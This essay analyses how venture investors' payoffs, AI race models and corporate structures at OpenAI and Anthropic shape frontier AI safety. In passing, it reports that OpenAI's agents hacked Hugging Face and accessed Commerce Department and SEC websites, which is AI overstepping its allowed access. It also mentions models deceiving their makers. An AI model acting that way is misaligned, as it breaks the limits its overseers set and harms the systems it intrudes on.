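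The claim that China's government is racing toward superintelligence has little support. The publication Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in China's main AI strategy, which is about spreading AI through the economy. In its latest five-year plan, the government says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. The governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), says the race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

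Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that China is determined to pursue such a race, but warn that the United States could provoke one. They note that in 2024 a congressional advisory commission called for an American "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, much like the one Altman had attributed to China. Chinese companies may still be strong competitors, and whether anyone can build superintelligence is a separate question.

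### Testing the view against AI's record in 2026

In November 2025 a group of scholars objected when the president of the European Commission repeated tech leaders' claims that AI would reach human reasoning the following year. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, they said the claims came from executives' financial needs rather than rigorous evidence. A year later, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unsolved since 1859. The scholars were right about the executives' motives, but the forecast has held up well, at least in mathematics.

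The proof refutes the view that AI's abilities are mostly a sales story. In *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, Doctorow (2026) was still warning in June of systems that can't do what their salesmen promise. In a passage from his book quoted in *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, he calls a language model "a word-guessing app" and says that more chips and data won't turn it into a superintelligence, any more than a horse will give birth to a locomotive. "Word-guessing" may fairly describe how a model produces text, but it is a poor guide to what the model can achieve.

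AI does more than 90% of the programming work at Anthropic, which also weakens O'Sullivan's charge that self-improving AI is speculation rather than observation. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already be an early stage of AI improving itself. Research as a whole speeds up less than coding does, though. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI does 90% of it instantly, the coding goes ten times faster, but the researcher saves only 45% of the week and gets through about 1.8 times as much work.

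Events have also weakened the claim that companies invented the danger of losing control of AI. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that, besides hacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Superintelligence is still only a forecast, though. Mathematics is unusually good for training and testing AI because a computer can check a proof step by step. A superintelligence would also have to excel at work that can't be checked that way, such as writing a business strategy or a peace treaty.

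Part of Doctorow's economic argument also holds. A model can prove famous theorems and still lose money for its owner if customers keep leaving for a better model. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue. Doctorow also cites an MIT finding that 95% of companies' AI projects had no measurable effect on profits. That is a reason to doubt sales forecasts, but it is weak evidence of what the best models can do.

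O'Sullivan's main argument is about who decides what kinds of AI get built, and he says it doesn't depend on whether AGI arrives. More capable AI makes that question more urgent. The White House accord in September left most of those decisions to AI companies. Görgen points out that the accord puts the companies' own boards in charge of audits and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish violations.

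## Whether investors' payoffs reward speed over safety

The White House accord lets AI companies' boards decide how much risk to take, and investors have a strong interest in those decisions. Investors could make many times what they paid for their shares if the company builds superintelligence first, but the most they can lose if the company causes a catastrophe is what they paid.

### Gains without a limit and losses with one

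Investors can lose no more than they put in because of limited liability, the legal rule that a company's debts don't pass to its shareholders. The victims of an AI disaster could sue the company for everything it owned, which might make its shares worthless, but they couldn't go after the shareholders' other property. Their gains have no such limit. At the listing, Spark's first Anthropic shares were worth about 75 times what it had paid.

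Limited liability exists for a good reason, since few people would buy a small stake in a business they don't run if they could lose their homes as a result. It also does little damage when a shoe company fails, because the company mostly owes money to banks and suppliers that chose to deal with it. An AI company might harm far more people than it could compensate. Its shareholders wouldn't have to pay for most of that harm, so the risk hardly affects what they will pay for the shares.

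An invented example shows how large the gap can be. An AI company has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth $100 billion to it. Cutting its safety tests short raises that chance to 12%, but also adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost other people $10 trillion.

| Outcome | Change in chance | Size | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company wins | +2 points | $100 billion gain | +$2 billion |
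| A disaster hits other people | +1 point | $10 trillion loss | −$100 billion |

On average, the company gains $2 billion and everyone else loses 50 times as much. The gain would outweigh the harm only if cutting the tests raised the chance of disaster by less than 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000.

Now suppose a venture firm paid $1 billion for 5% of this company. A win is worth $5 billion to the firm, so two extra points of chance at winning are worth $100 million. A disaster would wipe out the stake, so an extra point of that risk costs the firm $10 million at the price it paid. Even if the stake had already grown to $5 billion, the extra risk would cost $50 million, and the firm would still do better if the company hurried.

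The fund's managers have an even more lopsided bet, because they keep about a fifth of any profit and bear little of any loss. Suppose they have $1 billion to invest and can either turn it into $1.2 billion for certain or toss a coin for $2.4 billion or nothing. Both choices return $1.2 billion on average. The managers would earn $40 million from the certain profit, but the coin toss would earn them $280 million half the time, or $140 million on average.

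Limited partners expect venture firms to lose often, so a manager can explain a failed startup more easily than a decision to stay out of the decade's biggest winner. NFX tells its readers that even the best early-stage investors lose money more often than not. Managers still have a reason for caution, since one who loses everything will struggle to raise another fund.

### The benefits the example leaves out

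Optimists can object that the example includes the harm to other people but none of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices.

If AI companies keep the same 2.2% share, the company's extra $2 billion is its part of about $91 billion in total value ($2 billion divided by 0.022), and the public gets the other $89 billion. The $100 billion harm then exceeds the total benefit by only $9 billion. If cutting the tests added 0.9 percentage points to the chance of disaster instead of a full point, the harm would fall to $90 billion and hurrying would be worthwhile. If the risk were small enough, investors might even be too cautious for the public's good.

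But in a race, much of one company's gain comes from its rivals. When this company raises its chance of winning from 10% to 12%, part of that increase comes from competitors who would have built something similar. If they lose 1.5 points, only the remaining half point raises the chance that anyone builds superintelligence. That half point is worth $0.5 billion to the company and about $23 billion in total, and the expected harm is more than four times that total. If somebody will build superintelligence anyway, the public gains from one company's haste only by getting the benefits a little sooner.

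Nordhaus's figure may also be wrong for AI, because it is an average over half a century of mostly ordinary innovations. A company that alone controlled a superintelligence might keep far more than 2% of its value. If it kept 20%, the $2 billion would correspond to only $10 billion in total value. On the other hand, Doctorow observes that customers can switch chatbots very easily, which suggests that AI companies will keep only a small share, since they can't charge much without losing customers. The same competition that gives companies a reason to cut tests short may also pass most of AI's benefits on to the public.

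The result depends most on the extra chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If it is 0.01 percentage points, the expected harm is $1 billion and the optimists are right by a wide margin, even after allowing for rivals. If it is a full percentage point, they are wrong, even with Nordhaus's estimate and no allowance for rivals.

### Impatience or indifference to outsiders?

Belsunces Gonçalves complains that venture funds pursue rapid returns and that they are more willing to back risky investments with no regard for social value. An investor could do either one without the other.

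Investors who require high annual returns can reject safety work that would save the company more than it costs. Suppose a safety program costs $1 billion now and will prevent an accident that would cost the company $5 billion in ten years. Investors who require a return of 10% a year value that saving at $1.9 billion today, so they approve the program. Investors who require 20% a year value it at only $0.8 billion, so they reject the program.

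If the accident would instead cost strangers $5 billion and the company nothing, the problem is an externality, because even investors willing to wait a century would have no financial reason to pay for the program.

Venture investors are fairly patient by the standards of financial markets. Their funds last about ten years, while shareholders in a listed company can sell on any trading day. Venture firms seek high yearly returns partly to make up for the startups that fail, so a high target isn't proof of impatience.

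Investors don't always have to wait ten years, though, because they can resell shares privately or sell after a listing. Anthropic listed only nine months after Sequoia first bought in. Investors who expect to sell in two years care about the price at that point. If the next buyers could tell that a company had neglected safety, they would pay less, and the sellers would lose money even before any accident happened. But buyers can check a company's sales much more easily than they can check how well it tested for a rare failure. Early exits are therefore most likely to weaken safety work that outsiders can't see.

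A company can also behave impatiently even when its investors are patient. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a startup that misses its growth targets can lose its backers and have to close or sell itself to more aggressive owners. Its managers may think the company is much more likely to fail by falling behind than through a catastrophe. Managers also tend to stay in a job for only a few years, so any rare accident would probably happen after they leave.

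This pressure is probably stronger at OpenAI, with its heavy losses, than at Anthropic, which has plenty of cash.

On balance, the evidence for the externality is stronger than the evidence for impatience. The externality follows from limited liability and the size of the possible harm, regardless of the investors' character. The evidence for impatience is mixed and applies mainly to companies short of cash and to investors who expect to sell soon.

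*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model, treats competition as a third reason companies hurry, alongside impatience and harm to others that they don't pay for. The paper estimates how much each of these three causes adds to the pressure to race. A perfectly patient company that paid for all the harm it caused might still rush because a rival would otherwise take the prize, so neither longer-lived funds nor stricter liability would stop two companies from chasing the same prize.

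### Does a shared danger restrain investors?

A large enough catastrophe would hurt investors too. Suppose the disaster in the invented example would kill everyone. The venture firm expects to gain $100 million from haste, and its managers would keep $20 million of that. If ten partners share it equally, each expects $2 million in return for one extra percentage point of risk of dying. Partners who valued their survival and their families' at more than $200 million would turn the bet down. Many wealthy people would presumably set a higher value, so fear could restrain them, at least if they believed in the danger and thought their own choice would affect it.

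Venture capital partners would share the danger from an unsafe superintelligence, but that might not affect their decision to invest. If a rival will build the same system anyway, partners who decline to invest give up the potential profit and still face the danger. Economists and philosophers have built several models of this problem, which differ on how much a shared danger encourages caution.

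Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. In the model, each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster.

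A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

With two teams that know each other's capability, the leader chooses as much safety as it can without tempting the other team to overtake:

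winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The trailing team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it almost a 20% chance of a safe win worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of a safe outcome worth 0.5 to it. Both choices are worth about 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, the trailing team would cut its safety and win.

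If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 42% when enmity is 0.5 and 67% when enmity is 1. If capability can range up to 2, the chance at an enmity of 1 falls to 42%, because larger leads give the winner more room to be careful.

The race also leaves both teams worse off. At full enmity, each team has a one-in-two chance of winning and the winner has a one-in-three chance of avoiding disaster, so each team's average payoff is one-sixth. It would be one-half if both chose full safety. But a team that expects its rival to choose full safety can usually improve its chance of winning by being slightly less careful.

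Knowing less can make the teams safer, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5 at full enmity, and the chance of disaster drops from 67% to 50%.

### The "suicide region"

In Armstrong's model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, allows for a catastrophe of any size and concludes that a larger one still wouldn't slow the race. The players are two countries deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence. If the winner takes the whole prize, their payoffs are:

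deploying first = *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

coming second = −(1 − *p*)*D*

*V* is the value of the prize, *p* the chance that the AI is safe, *D* the damage each country suffers in a catastrophe, and *I* the cost of deploying. The expected damage, (1 − *p*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player subtracts one payoff from the other. That leaves *pV* − *I*, and the player deploys whenever the expected prize, *pV*, is larger than the cost, *I*.

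Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prize is $500 billion, deployment costs $100 billion, the AI has a 90% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player $10 trillion. Deploying first has an expected payoff of $450 billion minus $1 trillion minus $100 billion, or a loss of $650 billion. Coming second has an expected loss of $1 trillion, so deploying first is $350 billion better. If the damage doubles to $20 trillion, both payoffs fall by another $1 trillion and deploying first is still $350 billion better.

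In this example, a player will deploy for any prize above $111 billion, but deployment has a positive expected value only above $1.22 trillion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". A larger catastrophe widens the range because it raises the upper figure without changing the lower one.

Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. If a player believes its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, deploying first seems to cut the risk of a $10 trillion loss by 10 percentage points, which adds $1 trillion to the expected advantage of going first. Tan says Amodei, Musk and Altman are among those who justify competing this way. If both players overrate their own safety, both rush because of a mistaken belief.

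The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys immediately with the same chance of disaster. Suppose instead that the rival might also wait, and that nothing happens if both do. With the numbers above, waiting is better for a player who thinks there is more than a 35% chance that the rival will wait. If a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion, that threshold falls to 17.5%. A larger shared danger therefore encourages restraint, as long as each player thinks the other might also wait.

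Tan cites a RAND study in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly find that two players can settle on restraint if the damage from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Neither then gains by breaking that restraint. Tan replies that this applies before a race starts, and that once it is under way each player should expect the other to speed up. That may be too pessimistic. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that whether a rival races depends partly on what you do, so racing can provoke a rival that would otherwise have held back. It concludes that racing isn't in a player's own interest.

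*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarizes two more models of industry structure from 2026. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources toward speed. Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that choose how fast to advance when either could cause a disaster that hits both. The companies can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Companies also find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide what their AI systems can do.

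This last result seems to contradict Armstrong and his colleagues, who found that ignorance made teams safer, but in their model each team chooses once and can't respond to the other. When companies compete for years, each can slow down on condition that the other does too, but only if it can check. Repeated competition is closer to the AI industry, where companies release new models every few months.

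Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that people survive, would do little to slow the race unless it led to new rules. The months since the Hugging Face breach provide some evidence against this. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and Anthropic delayed its next model before any law required it. The pause and the delay were both short, and neither company left the race.

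### What changes when investors own shares in both rivals

One of Tan's remedies is to make the winner share the prize. With the numbers above, the loser would have to receive about 48% of it for both players to wait until deployment was worthwhile for them jointly. No company would voluntarily give a rival that much. But an investor with equal stakes in two rivals already has an even split and gains nothing when one beats the other, so its enmity, in Armstrong's terms, is zero.

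Some investors own stakes in competing AI companies, although the stakes aren't equal. Amazon, Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's MGX have all put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor who owns a piece of every contender has a financial reason to prefer a slower, safer race, while a venture firm with a large stake in one frontier company and none in its rivals has much more reason to want that company to win, whatever the risk. But Amazon and Nvidia also sell the computing power and chips that the race uses, so they could lose more in sales from a slower race than they would gain from the lower risk.

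The argument about shared damage also fits countries better than investors. Each country in the model suffers the whole catastrophe, but investors could keep most of their wealth in a serious disaster if it struck people far away. They would then share little of the danger that is supposed to restrain them. Even the ideal planner Tan uses as a benchmark counts only the two players' losses. If the planner also counted everyone else's, the best time to deploy would be even later.

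People don't always calculate like the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that fell only on the person who chose it. That risk could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

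The researchers had predicted that the size of the risk would affect participants' choices, but the data didn't support this. Participants' general taste for risk didn't explain their choices either. Their early choices, their opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind explained more. A game can't reproduce a decision about billions of dollars or human survival, and failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. Still, if a 90% risk to themselves didn't clearly make people more careful than a 10% risk, a small chance of a distant catastrophe may do little to restrain an investor who fears missing the next OpenAI.

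### When competition makes AI safer

Companies spend money on safety when customers notice the difference. A chatbot that invents facts loses business, so every AI company wants to fix that problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this everyday kind of safety. In the paper, one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation. Both the agencies and the provider can pay for extra safety training.

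The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because each hopes to cut its own accident costs and take customers from the others, and those gains partly cancel out across the industry. Under one plausible setting of the model, with five agencies selling fairly similar services, each wants about 1.5 times as much safety training as would be most profitable for the industry. But competition can also reduce safety spending, because more competitors mean thinner profits, and an agency with fewer sales has less to gain from making each one safer.

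The provider may spend too little on safety training. The training helps every agency at once, but the provider has to bargain with each agency over fees and captures only part of what the training is worth. In this model, a frontier company therefore underinvests in safety even with no investors pressing it to hurry. Minimum safety standards would raise spending on safety, although very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market.

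Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the model's main measure of public welfare doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers. The results therefore support the investors' claim that markets reward safe products, but only for faults that are common enough for customers to notice and cheap enough for companies to pay for.

Trout was surprised to conclude that, for rarer and larger accidents, the main problem isn't that AI companies can't pay for all the damage they might do. Trout tested this with a bill for $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could all pay that. In 2025 many AI startups probably couldn't, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed it only by raising more money. Anthropic could now pay it six times over with the money it held before its listing.

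To argue that something besides inability to pay must be at work, Trout asks whether Altman or Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash ready for a major accident. Trout thinks not, but this is only an intuition, and it doesn't address the disaster in the invented example, which would cost 500 times as much as $20 billion. No company could pay for that, so inability to pay is still a serious problem for the worst disasters.

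Trout thinks the bigger distortion is the race for market share. Work on preventing rare catastrophes attracts few customers, and rivals can copy the results. Trout cites, as signs of neglect, reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after releasing a model. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% said safety research should be prioritized more. The share who answered "much more" was higher when the survey's examples of safety research left out everyday problems such as biased decisions, which suggests that respondents were most worried about neglect of catastrophic risks.

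Optimism makes this worse. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, which economists call the winner's curse. Trout suggests that the company willing to build powerful AI fastest is likewise probably the one that most underestimates the danger. The same could be true of the investor willing to pay the most for its shares. Companies can't learn from a catastrophe that has never happened the way they learn quickly from small, frequent accidents.

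Investors do have one selfish reason to want the whole industry to be careful, which is that an AI disaster at one company could wreck the value of all the others. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, public opposition and new regulation hurt every American nuclear company. The industry responded by setting up its own inspection body, and members' insurance came to depend on the results of its inspections. But the nuclear companies acted only after the accident, and each AI company would still prefer to leave the caution to its rivals.

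Trout wants the law to require AI companies to insure against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they own together. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the company didn't fund the research. Trout's explanation of why companies neglect rare disasters doesn't depend on this remedy. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, reaches a similar view from antitrust law. Felstead accepts that AI companies may have some profit motive for safety but warns that fierce competition can distort it.

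### Evidence from real investors

*Steering the Singularity* (Nadeem, 2026) studies venture capital itself, whereas the work above concerns companies, countries or volunteers in a game. It sorts investors into four types (Accelerator, Guardian, Neutral Investor and Bridge Builder), each associated with different expectations about how a company will govern its AI. It also compares published practices at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Scale AI, including how they test models, release them in stages and disclose information. Nadeem finds a tension between investment that rewards acceleration and the long-term care that frontier AI needs.

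In the study's summary, Nadeem goes further and says that venture capital "systematically shapes" companies' safety practices and the pace of their releases. But Nadeem also says that the evidence comes from public documents and existing surveys, and that the study offers a framework and propositions to test "rather than causal estimates". The study therefore can't show that any company would have been safer with different investors. Several of the companies are also poor tests of venture capital's influence. Google owns DeepMind, and Microsoft and Nvidia have been public companies for decades.

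A better approach would be to follow many companies over time and check whether they shortened their safety tests after taking money from a particular kind of investor. Even that could mislead, because investors choose companies that already suit them. When Tallinn led a funding round at Anthropic, its founders already said they wanted to put safety first, so nobody can tell from their caution what difference his money made.

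## How much control investors have over AI companies

Investors who would profit if an AI company moved faster have several ways to pressure it. The most direct is a seat on the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. Shareholders elect the board and vote on large changes such as a merger. Investors can also set conditions before they invest, or refuse to join the next funding round. Employees who own shares are investors too, and they can threaten to quit.

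Withholding money works best against a company that needs it, such as OpenAI, which has heavy losses. Anthropic is less exposed because it had plenty of cash even before its listing. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion.

### OpenAI's profit cap and the crisis of 2023

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and any excess would go to the nonprofit. Khosla's $50 million, for example, could return no more than $5 billion. The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit arm, and OpenAI told investors it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

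The cap removed little of investors' incentive to gamble on superintelligence. Investors gained nothing from returns above 100 times their investment, but returns that large are rare even in venture capital. Below that level, investors wanted growth as much as they would have at any other startup.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no board seat and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. No other investor had a vote on the decision either.

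Altman was back within five days. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to go, according to Fortune (2026). Even Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the staff's letter. Several investors pressed for Altman's return, and some looked into suing the board. The dismissal also put in doubt a sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, in which the venture firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead the purchase. If the staff had left, OpenAI would have had almost no employees. The board gave way, and two of the directors who had voted against Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

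Microsoft got the result it wanted without having a vote. The staff's threat to leave was believable because Microsoft could offer every employee a job and already had the computers and the rights to OpenAI's technology that they would need to continue their work. But the employees also had their own motives, including loyalty to Altman, anger at the board for explaining very little, and the money they expected from selling shares. Nobody knows how many would have signed the letter without the share sale.

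The crisis is also weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. Fortune says the board reportedly acted partly on safety concerns, but the directors never publicly gave safety as the reason. The episode does show that a board can be legally independent of investors and still lose to them if the staff side with the investors. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure to that of Ben & Jerry's, where Unilever owned the company but could not easily remove its independent directors. The Ben & Jerry's board held out for longer, perhaps because its staff were easier to replace than AI researchers.

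### Funding on condition that OpenAI restructure

Investors got more from the contracts they signed afterward. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, the investors could ask for their money back if the company didn't restructure within two years. In the $40 billion round of 2025, SoftBank could cut its own investment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

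In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the company. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

The two attorneys general settled the terms with OpenAI in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and investors exchanged their stakes, which had capped profits, for ordinary shares with no cap. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security.

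This is the best-documented case of investors changing how a frontier AI company works. They made billions of dollars conditional on removing the cap, and the company removed it. But the company stayed tied to the nonprofit, mainly because two elected officials had the legal power to object. The Foundation may be less independent than it looks. When the restructuring took effect, almost all of its directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly be supervising themselves.

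Donors had even less power than investors. Musk had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years and received no shares. He sued, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, and in February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board rejected the offer. In March a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the lawsuit continued, and the company completed it seven months later.

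### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic separated voting rights from financial stakes before it sold shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of the prospectus it filed two days before trading began, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
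| N | Mainly strategic investors | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust together elect the company's whole board, as the blog Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. The founders' single Class F share decides the other three seats, because a rival candidate backed by every Class A share would still lose by 49.9% to 50.1%.

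Venture investors used to have their own seat on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board six weeks before the listing. Holders of preferred stock, the kind that venture firms usually buy, elected one director, Spark's Yasmin Razavi. An earlier version of the company's charter required either that director or 61% of the board to approve certain decisions. By October the charter gave the director much less power, mainly some influence over issuing new stock. Since the listing, a venture investor can stay on the board only if the founders or the trust want one there.

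The founders' majority came late; the first draft of the prospectus had no founders' share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a newsletter for deal lawyers. Without that share, ordinary shareholders would have elected the directors the trust didn't choose. Delaware law generally requires shareholders to approve such a change to a company's charter, so enough existing investors must have accepted losing that power.

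New investors accepted it too. Two days before trading began, Anthropic was offering 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each. The next evening, it announced the sale of 980 million at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers competing for shares are in no position to demand votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter that help explain why they don't mind. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class fell slightly behind. That doesn't prove founder control raises returns, since the most promising companies are the ones that can insist on it.

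The founders' voting power is far greater than their financial stake. Amodei owns about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and the other six founders hold similar amounts. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and keep the same say over the Class F share.

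The founders decide by majority how to use that share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares, so ordinary shareholders would decide. This should be rare, because seven founders can deadlock only if one abstains or leaves, or if a vote has more than two options. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Shareholders could then elect some directors but couldn't replace them all in one year.

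### What Amazon and Google can do without votes

Amazon and Google hold mostly Class N shares, so they can't vote to make Anthropic release a model sooner. But 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through the two companies' cloud platforms, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing Reuters. They can therefore put pressure on Anthropic in other ways, and it would likely be reluctant to upset either of them.

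Anthropic's bills put it under pressure even if nobody else does. Reuters counted at least $518 billion in computing commitments over ten years in the company's October prospectus. About 80% of that, or an average of $41 billion a year, is for commitments that Anthropic can't cancel or must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's $16.8 billion a quarter, these fixed payments would take roughly 60% of it. The company can afford a short delay, but a long halt would leave it paying for computers while its sales fell behind.

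Amazon and Google would receive much of that money, but they don't need to threaten Anthropic, because the contracts it chose to sign now limit how long it can afford to be cautious.

### How independent the trust is

Anthropic designed the trust to resist commercial pressure. The company says the trustees can make sure its leaders test models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting first place in the market above everything else.

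NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust acts through the directors it chooses. Those directors make up a majority of the board's authorized seats, so they could dismiss Amodei, the chief executive. The trust can't dismiss him itself, set strategy or run the company from day to day, and it has no direct power over any model.

In practice the trust has seldom had that majority. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board as one of the trust's directors in April 2026, but another, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. According to loops, the trust had not replaced Kreps by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust against the two Amodeis and Razavi, with Anthropic's chief executive breaking ties. So from February, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, until at least October, the trust's directors outnumbered the others for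 only a few weeks. Directors don't always side with whoever elected them, but the trust can't be using its power very energetically if it leaves the deciding seat empty for months.

The trustees have distinguished careers, mostly outside AI. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to run the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty in October. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. People with these backgrounds may be good at spotting a reckless chief executive, but they would have to rely on others to judge whether a model was likely to deceive its makers.

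### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic limited the power of its Long-Term Benefit Trust from the start. In the original design, which Anthropic explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust would elect a growing number of directors over time. But large enough majorities of the shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, so investors could hope to remove it if they were nearly united.

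For years, nobody outside Anthropic could check exactly how its trust could be overridden. In early October 2026, loops found no override in the company's charter. The charter allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholder consented. loops inferred that any override must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. The trust can also block some major decisions.

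Anthropic disclosed more in the prospectus it published four days later. Mowshowitz concludes from it that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree. The employees' Class E shares, which give them votes on a few matters but no money, are probably part of this arrangement.

If that reading is right, people who work at Anthropic, rather than its investors, now have the power to overrule the trust. A venture firm that thought the trustees too cautious would have to persuade the founders and the staff. But the staff also have a financial stake, because they hold options that, at the offering price, were worth on average about $80 more each than they cost to exercise. If the trust's directors halted a model and the share price collapsed, employees would have a strong financial reason to side with the founders against the trust, much as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman. But many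 of them took the job because they worry about AI, so they might support the halt instead.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives outsiders little power over the company. Delaware law doesn't set how much weight directors must give to the public purpose, and only shareholders can sue them for failing to balance it against returns. To sue at a listed company, shareholders need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A person harmed by an Anthropic model can sue over the harm but not to enforce the company's public purpose.

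### What Anthropic told investors about the danger

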